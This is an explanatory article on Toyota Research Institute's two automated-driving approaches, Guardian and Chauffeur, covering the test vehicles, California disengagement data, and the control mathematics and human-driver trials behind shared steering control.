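# Guardian and Chauffeur: Toyota Research Institute's Two Approaches to Automated Driving

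## Why Toyota Research Institute pursued two kinds of automated driving

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) is an American company that Toyota founded in 2015 to research artificial intelligence and robotics, with an initial investment of $1 billion. Its first chief executive, Gill Pratt, came from DARPA, the US defense research agency, where he had run a $100 million robotics competition. In January 2016, Pratt announced four aims for TRI in a speech at the CES trade show in Las Vegas (Toyota Research Institute, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES*, 2016). TRI would try to build a car "incapable of causing a crash", regardless of the driver's skill. It would also work to make cars usable by people who cannot drive, develop robots for the home, and speed up the search for new materials.

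TRI worked on two systems because people who drive badly and people who cannot drive need different kinds of help. Guardian protects drivers from their own mistakes. The person drives, and the system warns or intervenes only when it predicts trouble. Chauffeur is for people who cannot drive, and it does all the driving while it is on.

### The SAE levels

Most discussion of automated driving uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale, defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Level 1 gives the driver continuous help with either steering or speed. Level 2 helps with both at once, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the system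 alerts them. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over as long as it stays within its limits, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, hours and weather in which a system can work. Because these limits can vary widely, Level 4 is a very broad category. In a January 2017 interview with the journalist Evan Ackerman, *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt said it ranges from a car alone in a dedicated lane, which is not much different from a train, to a car that can handle Rome's worst traffic in the rain.

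Chauffeur fits on this scale, but Guardian arguably does not. Ryan Eustice, who led TRI's work on automated driving, told a Detroit conference in June 2018 that Guardian "doesn't really map onto the SAE definition", according to Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. The levels rank systems by how much work they take away from the driver, and Guardian takes away none. SAE's wording supports him, since the standard covers only systems that drive "on a sustained basis" and excludes stability control and automatic emergency braking because they act for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. SAE's summary chart does show emergency braking under Level 0, so Guardian could be placed there too, but it would stay at Level 0 however many crashes it prevented. Pratt preferred to picture "a perpendicular axis to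 the levels", a phrase from Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*.

### Series and parallel autonomy

Pratt had explained that second axis in April 2016 at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016), he distinguished three ways for a person and a machine to share a task. In series autonomy, one party gives a command and the other carries it out alone, as when a parent tells a child where to hit a golf ball and then stands back. Chauffeur works this way. In parallel autonomy, both act at once and their efforts add up, as when the parent and child hold the club and swing together. Guardian is an example of this. Interleaved autonomy falls between the two, with the person and machine taking turns as a pilot and co-pilot do.

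Anti-lock brakes are the simplest parallel system in an ordinary car. When a driver skids on ice, the system repeatedly releases and restores some of the brake pressure, even though the driver keeps the pedal down. The driver still decides to stop, and the system changes only how the car does it.

Pratt's other example came from DARPA. A woman with quadriplegia was trying to put a cube in a box with a robotic arm, which she controlled through a deteriorating brain implant. She could not do it alone. When software inferred what she was attempting and added small forces to the arm, she succeeded every time and could not tell when the help was on. To Pratt, this showed that a machine can help a great deal without taking away a person's sense of being in charge. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient moving a cube, not a driver whose car has just changed direction at speed.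 TRI later tried to get the same effect in a car with a technique it called blended envelope control.

### A trillion miles a year

Pratt doubted that self-driving cars would arrive quickly, mainly because developers had tested them over far fewer miles than Toyota's vehicles travel each year. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year and each lasts about 10 years, so roughly 100 million are in service at once. Each covers about 10,000 miles a year, for a total of about a trillion miles. As of 2016, the best developers had tested their cars over a few million.

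The gap matters because of rare faults. If a defect causes a crash once in every 100 million miles, three million miles of testing would have about a 3 percent chance of revealing it, but a fleet the size of Toyota's would encounter it about 10,000 times a year. Pratt also argued that most driving is easy, so a car can log many miles without meeting the situations it can't handle. His answer was simulation that concentrates on bad weather, near misses and reckless drivers. He acknowledged the weakness of this method to Ackerman, quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "Simulations are doomed to succeed." Engineers have to check a simulator against real driving, but they have the least real data on the situations in which crashes happen.

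In his keynote, Pratt set the limit at a handful of mistakes that injure or kill, "if not fewer", per trillion miles. He also put the world's traffic deaths at 1.2 million a year and its driving, to the nearest order of magnitude, at 10 trillion miles, which makes about 120,000 deaths per trillion miles. A handful would be more than ten thousand times better than human drivers manage. His reason was as much commercial as moral, since a few deadly defects a year can threaten a carmaker's existence. At CES in 2017 he asked whether Americans would accept machines that halved the country's 35,000 annual road deaths, and he doubted that they would.

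The estimate also applies best to a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere. A few hundred taxis running in good weather in a mapped district cover far fewer miles and encounter fewer unexpected situations. Pratt made an exception for tightly constrained routes, and in 2017 TRI thought it likely that several manufacturers would have Level 4 cars working in specific places within a decade.

### Handoff, vigilance and over-trust

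Pratt spent much of his next CES speech, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (Toyota Research Institute, 2017), on why it is so awkward for a car to hand control back to the driver when it can't drive itself. Such handoffs might otherwise seem a way to avoid the trillion-mile problem, since the car would drive only when it could.

At 65 miles per hour, a car covers nearly 100 feet every second. To give a person who is reading or texting 15 seconds to recover, a Level 3 system has to detect trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. It must also never miss a situation that requires a handoff, because nobody else is watching the road. Pratt concluded that Level 3 might prove as hard as Level 4. He chose 15 seconds as an illustration, and if five were enough, the system would need to detect trouble only about 500 feet ahead. But a shorter warning would not help the system catch every situation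 that requires a handoff, and some dangers develop in less time than any distracted person needs to recover. TRI built a test car with two sets of controls, partly to study how control should pass between driver and machine.

Level 2 avoids the need for a long warning by requiring the driver to watch all the time, but people are bad at that. Pratt cited Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who in 1948 published an experiment prompted by wartime radar operators. He had people watch a clock with a single hand that moved one step each second and occasionally, at random, jumped two. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed, even with their eyes on the clock, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Pratt tried a 20-second version on his audience, asking them to clap at each jump. About half did, and he then asked them to imagine doing it for two hours.

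Over-trust is a separate problem, because it affects people who have stopped trying to watch. The worst case Pratt could think of was a car that needs help once in 200,000 miles. An owner who replaces the car every 100,000 miles would see this about once in every two cars and would have no reason to expect it. Improving the system makes each failure more dangerous, at least until failures almost never happen. Mobility Engineering linked a lack of stimulation to a March 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a backup driver on board killed a pedestrian. However, Pratt pointed out that long-haul truck drivers have good safety records, perhaps because chatting on the radio keeps them alert, though he said experts disagreed about whether such side tasks help.

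How much this counts against Chauffeur depends on how Chauffeur is defined, and TRI gave two definitions in 2017. The highlights printed above the CES speech describe Chauffeur as Levels 4 and 5, while the transcript below them has "Level 2 through Level 5". TRI then adopted the narrower definition in *First Autonomous Test Vehicle Developed Entirely by TRI* in March 2017, and Toyota (2017) repeated it that September. Under that definition, the occupants are passengers with nothing to monitor, so the vigilance problem is a reason to skip Levels 2 and 3 rather than an objection to Chauffeur. Some confusion remained, however. In a white paper on its approach, Toyota (2020) still listed the vigilance decrement among Chauffeur's difficulties, a page after explaining that Chauffeur gives the human no role.

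### How the tracks compare

| | Guardian | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Time in control | Far less than 1 percent, for a normal driver | All of it, while the system is on |
| Liability, in Pratt's view | Mostly the driver's | Entirely the carmaker's, if it built the system |
| Required reliability | "Do no harm" | Close to perfect (Pratt, 2016); perhaps "significantly safer" than average drivers (Toyota, 2020) |
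| First benefit | As soon as a partial version prevents some crashes | Once the car can handle a whole journey within its limits |
| Who gains most | People who already drive, and those around them | People who cannot drive or do not want to |

The bottom row gives the case for Chauffeur. For a person who cannot drive, Pratt said in the keynote, "the guardian angel is not going to make the car drivable". No improvement to Guardian would change that. Guardian looks strongest in the row on first benefits, because carmakers can add crash prevention one feature at a time, while highly automated cars will take decades to make up much of the American fleet. The liability row gives Pratt's expectation, not settled law. The carmaker's position also looks weaker in the one case that would interest a court, a crash that followed an intervention by Guardian.

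Running both tracks cost less than running two separate programs. In the 2017 speech, Pratt described the perception and planning software as "basically the same" for both, and Eustice later spoke of a single technology stack. TRI did, however, work on Guardian mainly in Palo Alto, California, and on Chauffeur mainly in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Guardian also has to predict what its driver is about to do, whereas Chauffeur follows its own plan.

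### Whether Guardian need only "do no harm"

Pratt based Guardian's lower standard on that of anti-lock brakes. He said in the keynote that anti-lock brakes do not guarantee that a driver will avoid a crash, but do guarantee that they "won't make things worse". He added that the brakes had saved many lives.

Anti-lock brakes, Pratt's own example of a harmless system, have a more mixed record. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, analyzed crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found that the brakes had close to zero net effect on fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 percent, but fatal crashes in which a passenger car ran off the road rose by 9 percent. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where the system is most likely to act, that increase was 34 percent, according to Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6 percent for cars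 and 8 percent for light trucks. Consumer Reports (2009) quoted a source saying that the rise in run-off-road deaths was originally 28 percent and shrank as the public learned to use the brakes properly.

In 2020, Toyota stated the standard more cautiously, suggesting that society might judge Guardian by whether it does no harm "on average and as often as possible". This standard is easier to defend, but it replaces a guarantee with a comparison of crashes prevented and crashes caused. A car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a collision behind it, and one that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there can hit something else.

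Pratt's round numbers imply about one death for every 8 million miles of driving. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Guardian halved this rate but intervened wrongly once every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for a typical driver. It would make roughly 1,700 mistakes for each life saved, so it would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than one in 1,700 of those mistakes killed somebody. Needless nudges of the steering wheel would probably stay below that threshold, but needless emergency stops on a highway might exceed it. Across Toyota's whole fleet, the same error rate would mean 100 million wrong interventions a year. The reliability problem that Pratt raised against Chauffeur therefore also applies to Guardian, as a problem of false alarms, because Guardian has to monitor all of the fleet's trillion miles a year even if it acts on very few of them.

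If Guardian cannot make sense of a scene, it can do nothing and leave control to the driver, who is already steering, whereas Chauffeur must still get its passengers out of the situation. Researchers from TRI and MIT built this option into an experimental system, described in *CARPAL* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2020). They trained a neural network to predict a driver's path over the next three seconds and compare it with a backup path a computer might take. The system scores each path on how well it avoids obstacles and, with less weight, on how well it matches the driver's apparent intent. It takes over only if the backup scores better on average and the uncertainty about both scores is low. If the backup looks better but the uncertainty is high, it only warns the driver. This rule is stricter than a break-even rule, and Huang and colleagues justified it partly on the grounds that people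 are willing to forgive human errors but not automated ones.

In tests, the method caught dangerous situations with fewer false alarms than a simple rule that assumes the car will hold its current velocity, which raises alarms even when the driver is about to slow down. But the 30 hours of recorded driving came from a careful safety driver and contained no real emergencies, so the researchers created some by stretching a few of the recorded paths by 20 percent and inserting artificial obstacles into camera images. Because they used recordings, they also couldn't test whether a driver who felt the car intervene would resist it.

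## The test vehicles, from Platform 2.0 to P4

Between March 2017 and January 2019, TRI introduced four versions of a test car based on the Lexus LS, a large luxury sedan. It called each version a platform and intended all four for work on both Guardian and Chauffeur.

### Platform 2.0

Platform 2.0 was the first research car that TRI developed entirely by itself, though Toyota had worked on automated driving in the United States since 2005 and had shown an earlier research car at CES in 2013. TRI displayed Platform 2.0 on March 3, 2017, at Sonoma Raceway in California. The base car was the LS 600hL, a hybrid with a drive-by-wire interface that Toyota (2017) described as robust. In a drive-by-wire car, electronic signals carry commands to the steering, brakes and throttle, so a computer can issue those commands as easily as a driver can.

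The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Toyota did not publish the sensors' ranges. Their fields of view overlapped, partly so that the car would depend less on high-definition maps. A taxi that stays in one district can rely on a detailed map, but a car sold to the public will soon reach roads without one. Toyota expected its near-term systems to work on such roads. It presumably meant Guardian, since Pratt thought Guardian could reach customers sooner and more widely than Chauffeur.

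TRI also gave Platform 2.0 a "plug-and-play" design so that engineers could replace parts often. They produced the next version within seven months.

### Platform 2.1 and its second set of controls

TRI showed Platform 2.1 to investors in late September 2017. The main new sensor was a forward-facing lidar from the supplier Luminar, with a range of 200 meters. It measured more points on each object than the old lidar, and engineers could concentrate the points on whichever part of the scene mattered most. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 200 meters in about seven seconds. A computer can brake or change lanes in that time, but Pratt had allowed 15 seconds for a distracted person to take over.

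The software also gained new deep-learning models, which Toyota said detected objects and roads faster and more accurately, though it gave no figures. The models also picked out signs and lane markings, which TRI could use to build maps.

Platform 2.1 was the first car on which TRI demonstrated both approaches. Both used the same sensors and software, but the system used the results differently in each. Unlike Chauffeur, Guardian also had to monitor the driver's eyes for signs of distraction or drowsiness.

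TRI installed a second, fully working steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal on the front passenger's side. The wheel was haptic, meaning it could convey forces to the hands holding it. One person could act as the driver in an experiment while a safety driver in the other seat stayed ready to step in. Such experiments are dangerous in an ordinary car because the person being studied is also the last safeguard. With two sets of controls, researchers could try different ways of passing control between car and driver in difficult situations. TRI also planned to train software on the actions of expert drivers and use it to coach novices.

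A car with two modes can confuse the person in it, so TRI used the same scheme of colored lights, tones and screen displays in both. The center screen could show the lidar's points, which let the driver check what the car had detected. In Guardian mode, an alert warned of danger and, after the system had acted, prompted the driver to take control again. Guardian therefore also needs a handoff, although its driver was steering only moments earlier.

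### Four demonstrations on a closed course

That autumn, TRI released a video of Platform 2.1 performing two maneuvers in each mode (Toyota Research Institute, *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur Autonomous Vehicle*).

The first Chauffeur run, "Truck with Hay Bales", tested whether the car could detect unexpected objects in its path and change lanes to avoid them. "The Blocking Car" was harder because a stalled vehicle blocked the lane while another vehicle traveled beside the test car at the same speed. The test car slowed down, let the moving vehicle pass, went around the stalled one and returned to its original lane.

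In the first Guardian run, "The Drowsy Driver", the person at the wheel closed their eyes as the car approached a curve and did not steer. Guardian steered the car around the curve and kept it in its lane. According to Toyota's account of the investor event, the system warns the driver first in such cases and can brake as well as steer. In "The Reveal", a vehicle ahead hid debris on the road and then swerved around it. Guardian detected the debris, steered past it and kept control until the driver could take over again. TRI said the system perceived the debris when the vehicle ahead moved aside, so its advantage over a human driver was probably faster reaction rather than an ability to see through traffic.

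In both Guardian runs, the system took the controls and later gave them back. This is closer to what Pratt defined as interleaved autonomy, in which person and machine take turns driving, than to the parallel autonomy that Guardian was supposed to represent.

The runs show that the sensors, software and controls could work together in four prepared scenes, an achievement for a car that TRI had rebuilt within months. They are weak evidence of reliability, because TRI published no speeds and no count of failed attempts, and a system that failed one run in ten would still complete all four about two-thirds of the time.

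The Guardian runs also could not measure false alarms, because in both the car was heading for trouble and intervention was the right response. Measuring them would require many hours of competent driving in which Guardian should do nothing. Closed eyes are also an unusually clear sign of danger. A camera that tracks eyelids would miss the lapses of attention that Mackworth found in people whose eyes were open.

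### Platform 3.0 and P4

Platform 2.1 could detect distant objects only in front of it. Toyota (2018) announced its successor, Platform 3.0, on January 4, 2018, and showed it at CES the following week. The new version used the same base car, but its four Luminar scanning heads covered 200 meters in every direction. Long range to the rear matters most in a lane change. A vehicle approaching 30 miles per hour faster than the test car takes about 15 seconds to close a gap of 200 meters, so the test car can detect it well before moving into its path.

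Four shorter-range lidars sat low on the body, one in each front quarter panel and one in each bumper, to detect children and debris close to the car. According to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Introduces Next‑Generation Automated Driving Research Vehicle at CES®*, the long-range heads could also pick out dark objects, which are hard to detect.

TRI also wanted a design it could build more than once. Engineers shrank the computers, which had filled nearly all of the trunk, to a small box. CALTY, Toyota's design studio in Ann Arbor, hid sensors in a weatherproof roof panel that used space from the sunroof compartment. A Toyota workshop in Michigan was to start converting standard Lexus sedans into Platform 3.0 cars in spring 2018. TRI deliberately kept the numbers low because it had made three major updates in less than a year and expected more.

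The Guardian versions of these cars had two sets of controls, and the Chauffeur versions had one. Both used the same sensors, but TRI now described their software as "similar", whereas it had presented Platform 2.1 as a single set of sensors and software.

TRI introduced P4 at CES on January 7, 2019. P4 kept the eight lidar heads but was based on the newer LS 500h, whose chassis and steering responded more smoothly to automated commands. TRI added two side cameras and two high-dynamic-range imaging sensors, one facing forward and one backward. The high dynamic range helps when a scene contains both glare and deep shadow. TRI also adjusted the radar to cover more of the area close to the car.

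The larger change was in computing. Toyota said P4 could run more machine-learning programs at once and react faster to its surroundings, but again gave no figures. The computers drew their power from the hybrid battery, with the ordinary 12-volt battery as a backup. Engineers mounted the computer box upright behind the rear seats, which left the trunk floor free for luggage.

### Chauffeur on public roads

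TRI tested Chauffeur on public roads in Michigan and California with a safety driver on board. It suspended these tests in March 2018, days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Toyota spokesman Brian Lyons told The Japan Times (2018) that the death "may have an emotional effect on our test drivers". AFP reported in *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018) that the company wanted to give its staff time to "emotionally process" the event. Toyota declined to speculate about the cause and did not suggest that its own cars had the same fault.

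The explanation identifies a weak point, although it sounds like public relations. Chauffeur is meant to require little of its passengers, but a prototype depends on a safety driver, who has the same difficulty staying vigilant as the driver of a Level 2 car.

Road tests later resumed. In October 2019, Toyota announced that members of the public would be able to ride in P4 from July to September 2020 around Odaiba, a congested waterfront district of Tokyo with many pedestrians and tall glass buildings. The riders would be drawn from those who registered. TRI copied the district's most difficult road layouts and traffic situations at its test track in Ottawa Lake, Michigan. It also tested the software in Odaiba and near its offices in Ann Arbor and in Los Altos, California. A sister company in Tokyo, Toyota Research Institute-Advanced Development, was responsible for bringing the software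 to the public.

Toyota called this a demonstration of Level 4, but Japanese law required a safety driver in the car. Level 4 describes what engineers designed the system to do, and a ride with a safety driver cannot prove that the car would have managed without one. The announcement is evidence only that Toyota planned the demonstration, and the pandemic halted many companies' road testing for part of 2020.

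### What the California figures measure

California provides the only regular public figures on these tests. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report each year how far their automated cars had driven on public roads and how often they "disengaged", meaning that the system detected a failure or the safety driver took control. Consumer Watchdog did not list TRI among the companies required to report for 2017, so TRI's figures begin with the 2018 report. The table uses numbers from The Robot Report (2020) and its article on the following year.

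| Reporting year, ending November 30 | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 381 | About 150 | 2.5 |
| 2019 | 1,817 | 2,947 | 0.62 |
| 2020 | 2,875 | 1,215 | 2.37 |

The three years add up to 5,073 miles, about half of what Pratt assumed one ordinary Toyota covers in a year. Disengagements remained frequent afterwards. In *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025) counted 9,274 for TRI in the reports for 2019 to 2022, the most of any company and 24 percent of the state's total. Subtracting the first two years leaves about 5,100 for the last two.

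The Detroit News put TRI's rate for 2020 at 422.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, against 0.033 for Waymo, Google's former self-driving unit. TRI's rate was more than 12,000 times Waymo's, but disengagement rates measure how often people took control, which is a poor guide to how often the cars would have crashed.

Companies set their own rules about when a safety driver should take over. Many tell drivers to do so whenever they have any concern, and often there was no real problem, according to 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. A cautious company therefore looks worse than a bold one with the same car. TRI's reports do little to separate serious cases from trivial ones. TRI labeled almost all of its 2019 disengagements "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a phrase that could cover nearly anything, as a lawyer complained in Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle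 Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020).

Testing unfinished software on crowded streets also produces more disengagements than repeating an easy route. This may help explain why TRI's result became four times worse in 2019 and then recovered. P4 joined the fleet that spring, and TRI was preparing software for Tokyo, so its drivers may have been supervising newer, less finished code. The published labels are too vague to confirm this.

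The count excludes tests on test tracks, in simulation and in other states, as well as tests of any system below Level 3 (California DMV, 2020). TRI's figures therefore leave out all its work in Michigan and at Ottawa Lake, and presumably its Guardian tests too.

Even the best results are based on very few disengagements. AutoX, a Chinese company, ranked third in 2020 with 20,367 miles per disengagement, but it had only two disengagements. One more would have reduced the figure to 13,578.

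Ranking companies this way could also make testing more dangerous, because a company scores better when its safety drivers hesitate to take over. The DMV warned against using the reports to compare companies. By TRI's figures, its safety drivers took control every mile or two on average, so its California driving is no evidence that Chauffeur could complete long trips unsupervised.

California has since moved to better measures. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with data on system failures that affect driving, cars that become stuck, and hard braking. Braking counts as hard if, on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, a car slows by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The department explained that companies had wanted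 to stop reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. It adopted the new rules in April 2026, years after TRI's thousands of disengagements, so the new data cannot show which of those prevented a crash.

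## How Guardian shares control with the driver

In the summer of 2018, a TRI test car recorded a three-car crash on Interstate 80 in California. A person was driving the Lexus at freeway speed in the leftmost lane with its automated driving off. Its sensors were on to collect data about the tunnels and bridges around San Francisco Bay. Nobody was injured. Pratt argued in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019) that a future Guardian could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

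TRI's engineers built a simulation from the recording and used it to develop Guardian. They then restaged the crash on a test track with real vehicles and a soft dummy vehicle. Guardian accelerated the car clear of the vehicles closing in on it, which an ordinary emergency braking system could not have done. Pratt suggested that this might also have left the other drivers more room.

The restaging shows that this crash was avoidable, and that the car could avoid it once engineers had studied the event. It does not show that Guardian would have avoided the original crash, because TRI tested the system on the same crash used to develop it. Better evidence would come from testing Guardian on crashes the engineers had not used in development, mixed with near misses in which speeding up would be a mistake.

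Pratt showed two other track tests. In one, a car came out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too late for the test car to stop in its lane. The next lane was clear only briefly. Guardian warned the driver with sounds and images, swerved into that lane, and then swerved back to avoid an obstruction ahead. In the other test, a person drove a winding course lined with cones. The driver could easily clip a cone without Guardian, but Pratt said that with it the driver never hit one and neither the front nor the rear of the car ever slid, "no matter what input you give". He did not say how many runs TRI had made.

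The pop-out car left the driver almost no time to act, so Guardian in effect took over, as it had in the 2017 demonstrations. The slalom came closer to parallel autonomy, with the driver and Guardian steering together. TRI did this with blended envelope control, which Pratt presented as one of Guardian's most significant advances that year.

### Blended envelope control

A safety envelope is the changing set of positions and motions from which a car can still avoid a crash or a spin. Guardian's blended envelope control follows the driver's commands when the car is well inside the envelope, starts correcting them near the edge, and corrects them more as the danger grows. Pratt stressed that there is no on-off switch between the driver's control and Guardian's.

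He described the method only in outline. His account and later research suggest a cycle of five steps, which the computer repeats many times a second:

1. The sensors locate the road and everything near the car, and measure the car's own motion.
2. The software predicts where other road users may go over the next few seconds.
3. It computes the envelope from those predictions and from what the tires can do.
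4. It reads the driver's steering, accelerator and brake commands and works out where they would take the car.
5. If the car would stay safely inside the envelope, the commands pass through almost unchanged. If not, the software substitutes similar commands that keep it inside.

TRI took the idea from modern fighter jets, in which a flight computer translates the pilot's stick movements into commands thousands of times a second to keep the aircraft stable and within its limits, or envelope. TRI acknowledged that this is much harder in a car, because a car's envelope depends on its surroundings as well as its own dynamics. If a pedestrian steps off the curb, the envelope shrinks at once, even if the car is still traveling straight at a sensible speed. The computer then has to predict what the pedestrian will do to calculate the envelope correctly. The slalom did not test this, because cones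 do not move.

### The mathematics

Papers that TRI funded or helped write show how such a controller can work. They describe methods of the same kind as blended envelope control, but not necessarily the software in TRI's 2019 cars.

In 2017, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, treated shared control as an optimization problem. They worked at MIT with TRI funding. Their computer plans a series of steering and acceleration commands, u, by solving this problem:

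minimize J_h(u, u_h) + J_t(z, u), while keeping the probability of a collision below p_ε

Here u_h is the driver's current command, and J_h is a penalty that grows as the computer's commands differ more from it. The symbol z stands for the car's planned positions, headings, steering angles and speeds. J_t penalizes faults in that plan, such as jerky motion or straying from the middle of the lane. The designers choose p_ε, the highest risk of collision they will accept.

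The computer plans about nine seconds ahead but has no forecast of what the driver will do in that time. It therefore gives J_h nearly all the weight at the start of the plan and shifts weight toward J_t later. It represents each other road user as an ellipse that grows as the prediction becomes less certain. In one simulated case, a driver tries to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the system holds the car back because its predictions of where the other vehicles will be are too uncertain.

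This method handles traffic, but it assumes that everyone's current position is known and that another program supplies sound predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the real risk can exceed p_ε. Schwarting and colleagues also assumed that the tires would slide very little and tested the method only in simulation.

Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, worked on the opposite case in 2025, a sliding car with no traffic around it. The researchers, from TRI and the University of Michigan, described the slide with two quantities. Sideslip, β, is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. Yaw rate, r, is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis. The car counts as safe while the two satisfy this condition:

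h = d − (aβ² + bβr + cr²) ≥ 0

The positive constants a, b, c and d set the shape and size of an ellipse on a graph of β against r. The value of h is positive inside the ellipse, zero on its edge and negative outside. Inside, some combination of steering and power can still prevent a spin. A car just outside the ellipse can sometimes recover too, so the boundary is slightly conservative.

A controller that waited for h to reach zero would act too late. Dallas and colleagues therefore imposed a second condition:

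h″ + p₁h′ + p₀h ≥ 0

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes, h″ is the rate at which h′ changes, and p₀ and p₁ are positive constants that the designers choose. When h is large, most commands satisfy the condition. As h shrinks, the speed at which the car may approach the edge falls. Engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function. Among the steering and power commands that satisfy it, the computer looks for those closest to the driver's. The computer can also violate the condition slightly, at a penalty, so that the calculation always has an answer, which means the ellipse is not an absolute barrier.

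An earlier TRI paper, *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024), put both kinds of limit into one controller. The controller followed the driver's inputs unless the car was about to spin or leave the track. The 2025 version dropped the track limits but needed far less computation, which matters because production cars have limited computing power.

### How large the corrections are

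Pratt said that Guardian works by "nudging the driver back into a safe corridor", but the corrections in the 2025 simulations were far larger than a nudge. In one, the driver turns the steering wheel by 1.5 radians (86 degrees) and demands 856 newton-meters of torque at the rear axle, enough to spin the car. The filter removes up to 678 newton-meters (79 percent) of that torque. It also adds up to 11.4 radians (1.8 full turns of the steering wheel) of countersteer, steering into the slide to stop the car rotating. This turns the front wheels almost to their limit in the opposite direction from the driver's command. The car settles into a controlled slide, and the filter begins to return to the driver's commands.

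Each calculation took 38.7 microseconds on average. The researchers' real test car receives new measurements of its motion every 5,000 microseconds, so the filter could easily keep up. But that time covers only correcting the command. On a public road, the system would first have to detect other road users and predict their movements.

Dallas and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case, and a driver who is only slightly off course would need a much smaller correction. Their car was drive-by-wire, so the road wheels could turn without moving the steering wheel. In a car with a mechanical steering column, the large correction would turn the steering wheel nearly two full turns in the driver's hands.

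They also tested the filter on a closed course. The car had a motor in each wheel and steering on both axles, so it could imitate a car on a slippery road. A driver took it through circles and figure eights while drifting, or deliberately sliding. The filter did little while the drift was stable. Near the edge of the ellipse, it added up to 5.5 radians of countersteer, almost a full turn of the steering wheel. It cut torque by up to 407 newton-meters when the driver changed direction.

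During one such change, sideslip stayed within about 41 degrees and the car went where the driver intended. In a simulation that replayed the driver's recorded commands and followed them exactly, the car spun. The track runs are good evidence that the method works on a real car. The evidence that it prevented a spin is weaker, because the simulation used the same vehicle model as the filter, and a real driver who felt the car begin to spin might have reacted differently.

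This research is useful outside motorsport. Ordinary stability control keeps a car well short of the slides that an expert can handle. A system that can control a sliding car can respond in more ways when, for example, the rear tires lose their grip on a patch of snow.

### Trials with human drivers

Even a correct intervention could go badly if it startled the driver or the driver resisted it. A system could also incorrectly predict what the driver wants, or make the driver dependent on its help. TRI and its university partners have studied these problems mainly in racing simulators.

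The best evidence on startling interventions comes from an 83-person trial by Princeton and TRI. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety filters with no assistance. Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how close the car was to leaving the track or hitting an opponent. The "last-resort" filter did nothing until the safety margin was gone and then took over completely. The "human-centered" filter acted earlier. It chose an action thirty times a second, staying close to the driver's own action while not reducing the estimated margin by more than 30 percent in one step.

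Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under one of the three conditions, then five more minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants that they might receive help, so that expecting help would affect all groups alike.

The human-centered filter intervened during 30.3 percent of the session, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was about 40 percent smaller. Drivers using it had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without help. They also felt more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter, and their cars moved more smoothly. These results support Pratt's argument for gradual blending over a sudden switch. Drivers without help reported feeling most in control. The difference from the human-centered group was not statistically significant, but with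 only 25 to 29 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest reduction in drivers' sense of control.

Resistance is more dangerous when the driver and computer control the same steering wheel. For *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan worked with TRI researchers to build a simulator in which the two shared the steering and the computer alone controlled the speed. They had to cap the speed at about 62 miles per hour because otherwise "even minor disagreements" over steering would have caused significant failures. Guardian would have to manage such disagreements at highway speeds, with drivers who have had no warning.

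One way to prevent a struggle between driver and computer is to let the driver override the computer. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two arrangements on a simulated rural road at 50 kilometers per hour. In one, the driver and computer always steer together. In the other, the computer gives up control as soon as the driver pushes with more than a very light force. The second arrangement would suit Guardian poorly, because a driver who panicked and steered the wrong way would switch off the help when it was most needed.

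A driver may also resist because the computer has wrongly predicted what the driver means to do. *Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) studies how an assistant could tell whether a racing driver wants to pass an opponent or stay behind, and on which side the driver wants to be. If the assistant steers right when the driver means to go left, the two work against each other and the car will probably crash or spin. The team first recorded 48 people in a simulator. Only six showed a statistically significant preference for passing on one side, so an assistant could rarely predict a driver's next move from habit.

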